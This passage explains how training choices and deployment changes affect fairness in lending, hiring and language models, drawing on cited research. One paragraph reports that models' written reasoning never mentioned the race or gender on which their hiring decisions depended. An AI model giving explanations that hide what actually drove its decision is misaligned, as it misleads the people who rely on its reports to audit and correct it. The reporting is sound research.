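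One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes to show how often loans associated with each college go into default. The state alleged that Earnest used it until September 2017. The rate counted towards an applicant's total score, and higher scores brought better loan terms, so applicants could lose points because other people from their college had defaulted. The state also alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

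Earnest denied these allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the parties settled, so no judge ruled on them. The settlement does not give the variable's weight or approval rates by race, so readers cannot use it to calculate the size of the effect. It also does not establish whether the variable helped predict repayment.

Earnest agreed not to use the default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model, and to run fair lending tests every year. The state also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model at least partly to replicate decisions made under the earlier system. A model built that way could reproduce the effect of the default rate through other features, even if the default rate itself were removed.

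The July 2026 federal rule may make a similar claim harder to bring under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But the attorney general also alleged that using the variable was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Choosing between equally accurate models is a risk if nobody examines the choice, but it can also help developers reduce a gap in outcomes. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many such models, an idea that Black, Raghavan and Barocas helped to develop. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) separates it into two kinds. In procedural multiplicity, models reach equally accurate predictions by different routes, and in predictive multiplicity, they disagree about particular people. The lender's two models show both kinds, since they rely on different features and disagree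 about 32% of applicants.

A developer can train many models, discard those that are not accurate enough and choose the one with the smallest gap in outcomes between groups. In US law, such a model is a less discriminatory alternative, an equally effective option that a plaintiff can point to in a disparate-impact claim. Emily Black and other legal and technical scholars argue that firms should look for such models themselves.

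Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) showed in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that when base rates differ, reducing the gap necessarily lowers accuracy only for models that are already very accurate. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with an optional factor that makes false positives count for more or less.

Suppose again that 500 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 200 of group B's would repay. The lender's income model has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A rule that approved all 700 applicants who would repay, plus 300 from group B who would not, would select 500 people from each group. Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 300 / 1,300, or 23%, so its usefulness would be 0.77. The income model could therefore have an alternative with no gap in selection rates and no loss of usefulness.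 But that rule requires knowing who will repay, and income and credit history may not contain enough information to come close to its results. Laufer and colleagues also point out that even if an alternative exists in theory, that does not mean anyone can find a realistic model that matches it.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) examined how much simple retraining can narrow gaps in selection rates. They trained 5,000 models on each sample of 3,000 records from public data on income, employment and mortgages. The difference between the largest and smallest gaps was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. These are differences between extremes, so a developer who started with a typical model would gain less. The researchers also expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders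 use.

Someone could always train one more model, so Hays and colleagues devised a rule for when to stop. The expected benefit of another model is the probability that it will beat the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. After t models, with 95% confidence, that probability is at most

1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

After 100 models, the chance that the next one will improve on the best so far is at most about 7.4%. If the best model has a gap of 4 points, the next can improve on it by at most 4 points, so the expected benefit is no more than 0.3 points. The developer can stop when that benefit is worth less than the cost of training another model. In the experiments, each new model's actual benefit fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. Training each one cost about $0.00004, though a large commercial model would cost far more.

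### Whether the gain will last

If a model is chosen because it has the smallest gap on the test data, that gap is probably small partly by luck. Suppose 100 equally accurate models have an average gap of 12 points. Their true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test measures each gap with an independent error whose standard deviation is also 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 5 points, but that model's true gap will be about 8.5. Roughly half the apparent improvement will disappear with new applicants, even if they come from the same population.

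Laufer and colleagues use an extreme case to show that measured results can mislead. A rule could approve exactly the good risks in a firm's original data and everyone in a later set of applications. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but be useless for lending. They therefore argue that a court should ask how well an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, and should be more sceptical of a complicated model than a simple one.

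Developers can reduce the role of luck by choosing a model on one set of records and measuring its gap on another. Laufer and colleagues tested this on census data by training up to 100 models, selecting the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set and checking it on separate test data. On average, searching through more models produced a smaller gap on the test data, with no loss of usefulness. As the number of models grew, the selected model was less likely to be the best one available, but it was still an improvement. The variation that Hays and colleagues found was also more than luck, because they measured each model's gap on the full dataset, not just on the sample used to develop it.

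Testing on separate data protects against chance results but not against a change in applicants. In the lending example, the income and history models would have performed identically on any number of records from the original population. A search would have provided no basis for choosing between them unless it included a stress test with fewer credit histories in group B.

Once the newcomers apply, the income model is clearly the less discriminatory choice. It is harder to say whether the lender did anything wrong by using the history model. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging a firm's past conduct by the data it had before releasing the model, since otherwise a plaintiff could pick whichever of many similar models happened to do better later. They consider it more accurate to add the new data when deciding which model to use from now on.

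## How training objectives and optimisation methods affect groups

A developer can change how training works instead of choosing among finished models. The training objective is a formula for how bad a model's predictions are, and the optimisation method is the procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the result. Changing either can affect how the model treats groups, even if the data stay the same.

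### The average-loss objective

Most training minimises the average loss. A loss is a number for how wrong the model is about one record. In the simplest version it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, so the average loss is the error rate. (Real training uses smoother losses that also depend on how confident the model was.)

Suppose the lender has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, and its model is wrong about 20% of each, making 180 + 20 = 200 mistakes. A change in the weights would lower group A's error rate to 18% and raise group B's to 35%. The model would then make 162 + 35 = 197 mistakes, so training would favour the change, even though group B's error rate would rise by 15 points and group A's would fall by only 2. Because group A has nine times as many records, the average loss falls whenever the harm per record in B is less than nine times the gain per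 record in A.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

Write L for a group's average loss and p for its share of the records. The usual objective and two common alternatives are then

average loss = p(A) × L(A) + p(B) × L(B)

reweighted loss = p(A) × L(A) / p(A) + p(B) × L(B) / p(B) = L(A) + L(B)

worst-group loss = the larger of L(A) and L(B)

Reweighting divides each record's loss by its group's share, so a record from group B counts nine times as much as one from group A. Researchers call worst-group training "group distributionally robust optimisation" (group DRO). The table adds a third possible model to the two in the example.

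| | Group A error | Group B error | Average error | Sum of group errors | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 40% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 18% | 35% | 19.7% | 53% | 35% |
| Model 3 | 24% | 15% | 23.1% | 39% | 24% |

Minimising average loss selects model 2, reweighting selects model 3 and group DRO selects model 1. Reweighting reduces total accuracy (model 3 makes 231 mistakes instead of 197) and still lets one group's gains outweigh another's losses. Group DRO prevents that, but it counts only improvements for the worst group. If no model could get group B's error rate below 30%, an error rate of 10% in group A would score no better than one of 30%. With both methods, as in Amsterdam, the developer needs people's group membership to train the model but not to use it.

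Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared the three objectives on three datasets in which a shortcut usually gives the right answer. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Waterbirds places pictures of land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. Each group is a combination of the correct answer and the shortcut, such as blond men. Their version of group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it after each step in which the group's loss is high, which shifts the emphasis to whichever group is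 doing worst.

| Accuracy in the worst group (average accuracy in brackets) | Average loss | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on the images, but on the sentences it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

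### Why reweighting can stop working

These results came from models whose settings the researchers had tuned to help the worst-performing group. With standard settings, a large network can fit every training record almost perfectly. Its losses are then close to zero in every group, so multiplying one group's losses by nine adds almost nothing to the total. The weights matter when the model can't fit every record, because they then affect which mistakes it makes.

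In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They made one animal count up to 256 times as much as the other during training. The weighting strongly affected predictions early in training, but for most weights this effect disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test photograph, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, about the same as the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting points.

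An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights inside the network, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty because the influence of a group's weight would then depend on a setting unrelated to groups.

The problem can get worse as models grow. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested reweighted networks of different sizes on recognising blond hair. The smallest had an error rate of 25.6% in its worst group. In networks large enough to fit all the training images, that rate exceeded 60%, although average error had fallen. The researchers argue that such a network can fit the data by treating men as dark-haired and memorising the few blond men it has seen. A rule based on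 hair alone would leave it more photographs to memorise, because hair colour is sometimes ambiguous. But treating men as dark-haired fails on blond men who were not in the training data.

Discarding records from the larger groups worked much better than giving extra weight to the smaller ones. A large network trained on a balanced subset of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small network trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst-performing group. In the smaller dataset, the shortcut no longer explains most of the examples. However, large networks are usually most accurate on average when trained on all the data. Reweighting did change the results of Amsterdam's Smart Check model, but that model was far simpler than these networks.

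### What later work recommends

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that subsampling or reweighting could match more complicated methods. It also found that information about groups mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A lender with few records of group membership might therefore do best to keep them for validation.

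Another approach retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using records held out from the original training. The last layer works like a linear model whose features are the outputs of the earlier layers. Retraining it can help if the network has learned to recognise both hair and gender but its last layer relies too heavily on gender. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why this works and found that retraining did not improve on the original model when the held-out records had the same group proportions as the training data, but helped a great deal when the groups were better balanced.

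A last layer has relatively few parameters and often cannot fit every held-out record, so the choice of loss weights matters again. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to set them in this case. The held-out set may also not need exactly balanced groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that four retraining methods kept or improved their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA with an unbalanced held-out set of the same size, which would help when examples from a small group are expensive to collect.

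### Regularisation and stopping time

The L2 penalty is a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Stopping training after a few passes has a similar effect. The 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show how much these choices can matter when the data do not change. The table gives test accuracy on CelebA.

| Training settings | Average loss: all images | Average loss: worst group | Group DRO: all images | Group DRO: worst group |
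|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, full training | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy varied by no more than 4 points, while worst-group accuracy ranged from 25% to 88%. Neither regularisation nor group DRO helped on its own. A regularised model has to make some mistakes in training, and minimising average loss concentrates them in the smallest group, where they raise the average least. Group DRO spreads them more evenly across groups.

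Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. For a model trained on Waterbirds with group DRO and a strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. To compensate, the researchers added C / √n to each group's loss, where n is the number of records in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

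### The optimiser

The optimiser determines how the errors in each batch change the model's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam divide this step by the typical size of the weight's recent gradients. If a weight that matters mainly for group A has a steady gradient of 0.9, and one that matters mainly for group B has a steady gradient of 0.1, SGD moves the first nine times as far. RMSProp moves both by about the same amount, so the model may learn what it needs for group B sooner.

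In *Some Optimizers are More Equal* (NeurIPS 2025), RMSProp and Adam consistently produced fairer models than SGD at similar accuracy. The experiments used the image datasets CelebA, FairFace and MS-COCO, and measured demographic parity, equalised odds and equal true positive rates. But *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports the opposite for CelebA, where models trained with SGD tended to be more accurate and have smaller accuracy gaps than those trained with Adam. Different tasks, settings or fairness measures could explain the conflict. In the benchmark, the best optimiser also varied between datasets, and the choice of optimiser affected fairness more consistently than model size or batch size did. Developers therefore have good reason to compare optimisers rather than assume that Adam will be fairer.

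### Random seeds and the order of the data

Two training runs with identical settings can, by chance, produce models that differ in how they treat groups. The random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training records. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated these two effects in small networks that predicted people's incomes. For each comparison, they trained 50 models on the same records and tracked the average of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

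The gap between groups rose and fell almost identically across runs that used the same order of training data but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 across runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. Within a single run, the gap also changed sharply from one pass to the next, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during training was almost twice that of any other group.

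The last records a network sees during training have the most influence. The researchers trained finished models for one more pass through the same data, ordered so that the final batches had equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the gap about as much as established bias-correction methods. Final batches with three low-earning women for every high-earning one widened the gap, with little effect on overall accuracy. Someone could therefore make a model less fair by reordering its training data, without changing any records.

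A fairness test of one model is therefore weaker evidence about another model trained in the same way, and comparing two training methods on one run each can be misleading. Repeating the training is expensive for large models, but Ganesh and colleagues found that the variation can be estimated from a single run, because the fairness gaps at different points in one run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps across 200 separate runs.

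### Training that protects privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, so that nobody can learn much about an individual from the model. The usual method computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a limit S, averages them and adds random noise. Records from a group that is hard for the model to fit tend to have long gradients, so shortening reduces their influence more. If S is 1, a gradient of length 12 keeps a twelfth of its influence, while one of length 3 keeps a third. The noise also does more harm to a small group, because fewer records move the model towards accurate predictions for that group.

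Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this on handwritten digits by cutting the number of training examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Shortening the gradients without adding noise reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%. The full private method, which does both, reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s was still 98%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained models to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group.

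Later results are mixed. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) found that private models nearly as accurate as ordinary ones did not have systematically larger gaps, which suggests that poor training caused some of the earlier harm. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested private training on six datasets and found that it significantly widened the accuracy gap in four. Tuning the settings specifically for private training narrowed the gap in two of those four, and in one it was no longer significantly worse than under ordinary training. The effects also depended on the measure. On an employment-prediction dataset, equalised odds got worse but the accuracy gap did not. An organisation that adds privacy protection therefore needs to repeat its fairness tests.

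### Preference training in language models

After the main training, developers of language models usually add preference training, which uses comparisons between possible responses. In one common version, they train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

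Preference training can reduce bias when the comparisons target it. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports that DPO on 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased response, lowered measured gender bias in three language models. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) used a reward model designed for social bias and outperformed DPO on several benchmarks by scoring the responses in each group relative to one another. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) examined overt and covert racial bias and concluded that existing preference methods were inadequate for mitigating it. The results may differ partly because the studies used different tests, since a model can learn to avoid one kind of stereotype without losing others.

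A total score can hide differences between types of bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 reward models on pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not. Leading models preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and jobs. A model that avoided the stereotype in 56% of the 976 pairs about race and 43% of the 827 about jobs would score 50% overall, which looks neutral. Models that scored higher on a standard benchmark for reward models tended to stereotype less by race (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, more by gender (−0.37).

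Reward models can also introduce bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that, on a test of social bias, one reward model preferred the correct answer in 33% of questions about Asian nationality and 55% of those about Italians. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found widespread differences by race and gender in models that score images, especially for prompts about occupations. Neither result shows how biased a language or image model would become after training on those scores.

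The evidence points to several sources of dialect bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found little text resembling African American Language in the data used to train reward models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared passages in standard American English with equivalent passages in African American Vernacular English. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words from the dialect but often penalised whole answers written in it, depending on the model and task. Yang also found differences in how models learned from the two versions before any preference training, so better reward models alone would probably not remove the bias.

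### Advertising delivery

In advertising, the objective can produce a disparity even if every prediction is accurate. Suppose an employer pays $100 to advertise a job to men and women. Shops compete harder for women's attention, so showing the advert costs 1 cent per man and 1.2 cents per woman. A platform that maximises views will show it to 10,000 men and no women, because even a small price difference makes men the cheaper choice every time. Showing it to equal numbers would reach 4,545 of each, or about 9% fewer people in total. Real auctions are less extreme because prices vary within each group.

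Maximising clicks can have the same effect. If 3% of men and 2% of women would click on the job advert, and views cost the same, showing it only to men gets the most clicks. Even if these predictions are correct, the women who would have clicked never see it.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) demonstrated skewed advert delivery on Facebook even when advertisers had chosen a highly inclusive audience, so an audit of targeting choices alone would have missed the skew. The advertiser's budget and the content of the advert both contributed significantly. The study attributes the skew to market effects and to Facebook's own predictions of which adverts would be relevant to whom.

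### Is bias only a data problem?

Bias in a model can come from training as well as from its data. In the CelebA experiments, changes to the objective and settings raised worst-group accuracy from 25% to 88% on the same images. Changing only the order of the records can also widen or narrow a gap between groups.

A more plausible claim is that optimisation mostly magnifies imbalances already in the data. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that, in simulations with 90% of the records in the majority group, very large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were balanced, large models did better than every small one. Hill and colleagues' results on retraining also support this claim. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) adds theoretical support by showing that the error caused by private training shrinks as a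 group's share of the data grows.

But balancing a dataset does not remove every disparity. Demelius and colleagues cite research in which private training disproportionately harmed even over-represented groups, perhaps because their data were more complex. In the earlier example of time spent in a job, the weight was still wrong for both groups when each had the same number of records. In the advertising example, the disparity came from prices and would have occurred without any training data.

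When a gap depends on both the data and the training method, there is no single correct way to say how much of it each one causes. In practice, it matters more which one the developer can change. If collecting more records from group B is expensive, subsampling or group DRO may help immediately. Neither method can repair a faulty label. Group DRO would not have corrected the hospital model, for example, because that model already predicted Black patients' costs accurately.

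## How a tested model changes when it is put to use

A fairness test can become a poor guide when the system changes, even if the applicants stay the same. An organisation may move the threshold, compress the model to save money, or add instructions and documents to a language model's input. A supplier may replace the model, and staff may apply its advice unevenly. Each of these changes can create a gap between groups that the original test could not have shown.

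### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 in each of two groups, but the standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Group B's scores might cluster more closely around the average because the model has less information about its members, for example if many have short credit files.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
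|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 0.86 (A selected less) |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 (B selected less) |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.14 (B selected less) |

A test at a threshold of 0 would show no gap in selection rates between groups A and B, but at a threshold of 1, group A's rate is about seven times group B's. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would report a ratio of 1 whatever threshold the employer used, because it uses the median score.

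Organisations often have little choice about the threshold because it depends on their budget or number of places. With 1,000 applicants from each group and 1,000 places, an employer can use a threshold of 0. If cuts leave 182 places, the threshold rises to 1 and group B gets only 23 of them. A rush of applicants has the same effect. With 1,000 places and about 11,000 applicants, half from each group, the threshold is again 1, even if the extra applicants have the same range of scores as the original ones. When selection is a burden, group A is disadvantaged instead. A welfare office that investigates the highest scorers would direct a larger share of its investigations at group A as its budget shrank.

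An organisation can anticipate this by using the original test scores to calculate selection and error rates at every threshold it might adopt. This needs no new data, but the estimates become less certain at high thresholds because fewer people score above them. For example, of 1,000 people tested from group B, only about 23 would score above 1.

### Pruning

Large models are expensive to run, so organisations often compress them after training. Pruning removes weights, or whole layers of a network, that seem to contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely by rounding it to the nearest available value. There are 256 possible values with 8 bits per weight and only 16 with 4 bits.

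Either method can be applied to the invented lender's score of 0.6 × S + 0.4 × H, with approval at 0.5. If pruning removes the smaller weight, no decision changes, because credit history (H) never affected one. If quantisation rounds both weights to the nearest half, each becomes 0.5, and a long credit history alone is now enough for approval. If income and credit history are again unrelated among good risks, the lender now approves 96% of good risks in group A and, after the newcomers with short credit histories have joined, 90% in group B. The original model approved 80% in both groups, so rounding helps good risks in each but creates a six-point gap between them.

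Developers usually check a pruned model's average performance, which a small group barely affects. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) examined networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. When researchers removed 95% of the weights, the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled people as blond rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women. The relative increase was 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, although women still had the higher rate.

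Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, pruned a speech recognition system built on the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper. They removed layers two at a time and, after each removal, retrained the part that connects Whisper to a language model. The table gives the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words.

| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
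|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 |

Removing two layers seems to improve the system on average, but it made the system worse for Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate. Removing eight nearly doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates hardly changed because both rates roughly doubled. The gap in points would matter more to someone dictating a message, since removing eight layers added about 24 mistakes per 100 words for Black speakers and about 13 for Asian speakers.

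A form of retraining that needs little computing power lowered the error rate for every group, but Black speakers' error rate rose relative to that of other groups. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a second collection of recordings, gaps between accents in English and Dutch persisted after pruning but did not clearly widen. *Less Is More?* (2025) found a similar risk in language models that summarise opinions, where heavier pruning could reduce fairness even when overall performance was maintained.

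### Quantisation

Much of the evidence on quantised language models comes from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For instance, a man and a woman attend an engineering event, and the model must decide which is the engineer. The right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man may reflect a stereotype.

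Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three language models 12,148 such questions, five times each, at several levels of precision. Of the questions to which the original model had never given a stereotypical answer, fewer than 1% drew at least one at 8 bits, compared with 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0% to 21.1% at 3 bits, depending on the model. A developer would probably notice the damage at 3 bits, because the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, also worsened by 10% to 83%. The damage would be harder to notice at 4 bits, where Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 2.8%, even though the model gave stereotypical answers to 5.6% of the questions it had previously answered without bias.

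Answers can also change in the other direction, and the two kinds of change may cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, but the overall score did not change significantly. Answers the original model had been uncertain about were the most likely to switch. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for one group and improved by as much as 14.1% for another, although these extremes came from different models.

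A lower bias score does not necessarily mean better treatment either. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested 50 combinations of model and quantisation method and found fewer biased answers in 26. In 20 of those, the model also answered "unknown" more often when the question did contain the answer. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and needless "unknowns" rose by 16, while accuracy hardly changed. Rath and Maliakkal had found the opposite tendency, with quantised models choosing "unknown" less often, but they used only questions for which "unknown" was correct. Paxton and colleagues also tried five prompt wordings, and biased answers changed in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 combinations.

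*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) recommends 8-bit over 4-bit models, because 8-bit quantisation significantly changed about 2% of its bias measures and the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. This is a sensible default but does not replace testing. On one prediction task, a Llama model favoured one group over another by 6.1 points, and one quantisation method reduced this gap to 0.2 points at 4 bits but increased it to 13.8 at 8 bits. The size of the risk for lending or hiring is also uncertain. Hua and colleagues found negligible effects when models predicted incomes or loan defaults. Significant changes were most common on a test in which models answered polarising questions while playing members of different social groups.

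### Realistic prompts

The text around a case can affect a language model's decision as much as changing its weights can. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates. They used pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names, and told the models not to discriminate. In simple tests, interview rates were almost equal across race and gender.

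The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. For one open model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11. An audit that tested only for discrimination against Black or female applicants would have missed these gaps. The gaps remained after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from the description of Meta's culture, which they had suspected were the cause.

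Small changes interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With Meta's description, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The gap disappeared when they explained their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the explanations would not have exposed the problem. Among 63 résumés where one model's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

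Removing names would not have been enough, because models also favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from a historically Black college. For open models, the researchers found a more reliable remedy. They identified a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates Black from White candidates, and moved every candidate to the midpoint. If the two groups averaged 3 and 1 along that direction, for example, every candidate would get 2. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An organisation that rents a model and cannot alter its internal workings could not use this method.

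Karvonen and Marks did not reproduce a full hiring process, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. But later evidence supports the direction of their results. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that 29 language models tended to favour female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

### Retrieved documents, personas and memory

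Organisations often connect a language model to a collection of documents. Software retrieves relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and if those passages contain stereotypes, the model may repeat them. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* measured this with BBQ questions that did not give enough information to answer them. The score was the share of answers that followed a stereotype minus the share that went against one. Retrieving stereotyped sentences raised the score for gender in all 16 models. One large Qwen model's score rose from −0.5 to 12.2, so the model would have appeared almost neutral in a test without the documents. Sentences that reversed the stereotypes lowered the score in most models.

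Few employers keep a document collection made up of stereotypes, so these figures indicate how sensitive the models are rather than how biased an ordinary system would be. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) also found that retrieval often made language models less fair, mainly those with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A collection can also disadvantage people by leaving out their group or language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a welfare scheme in Santali, an Indian language, and gets an answer based on an English document or no answer at all. The remedy is to check which groups and languages the documents cover, since retraining the model would not supply the missing documents.

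Developers also use instructions to give a model a persona. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested 23 personas that differed in characteristics such as gender, religion and profession, and found that the personas affected how well AI agents carried out unrelated tasks such as managing databases. A model can be told which demographic group it is addressing either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the instructions that an organisation places before the user's messages. *Position is Power* (2025) found that all the models it tested showed more bias when the group was named in the system prompt.

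Some assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, using questions whose correct answers do not depend on who is asking. The models took the test without a user profile, with profiles of wealthy and well-connected users, and with profiles of disadvantaged users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% for advantaged users and 77.4% for disadvantaged users. DeepSeek-R1 had a larger gap between the two groups, scoring 81.6% for advantaged users and 76.6% for disadvantaged users. Several other models also did better for advantaged users, but one small Qwen model scored almost 7 points lower for them than for disadvantaged users.

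Memory matters more when a system makes repeated decisions about the same person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that inferred once that someone was "likely low income" and then applied the label in every later interaction. The person may be unable to correct the mistake, because no official record contains it. A fairness test that starts each case with an empty memory cannot detect a label carried over from an earlier interaction.

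### When a provider changes the model

Many organisations rent language models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. They send each case to a named model over the internet, and the provider controls what runs under that name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) investigated how long a fairness audit of such a model remains accurate. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in their universities and their names, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

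Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The table shows its results for one unchanged business pitch. Each figure is the difference in the average amount invested, divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
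| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name* | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name* | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name* | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name* | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name* | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
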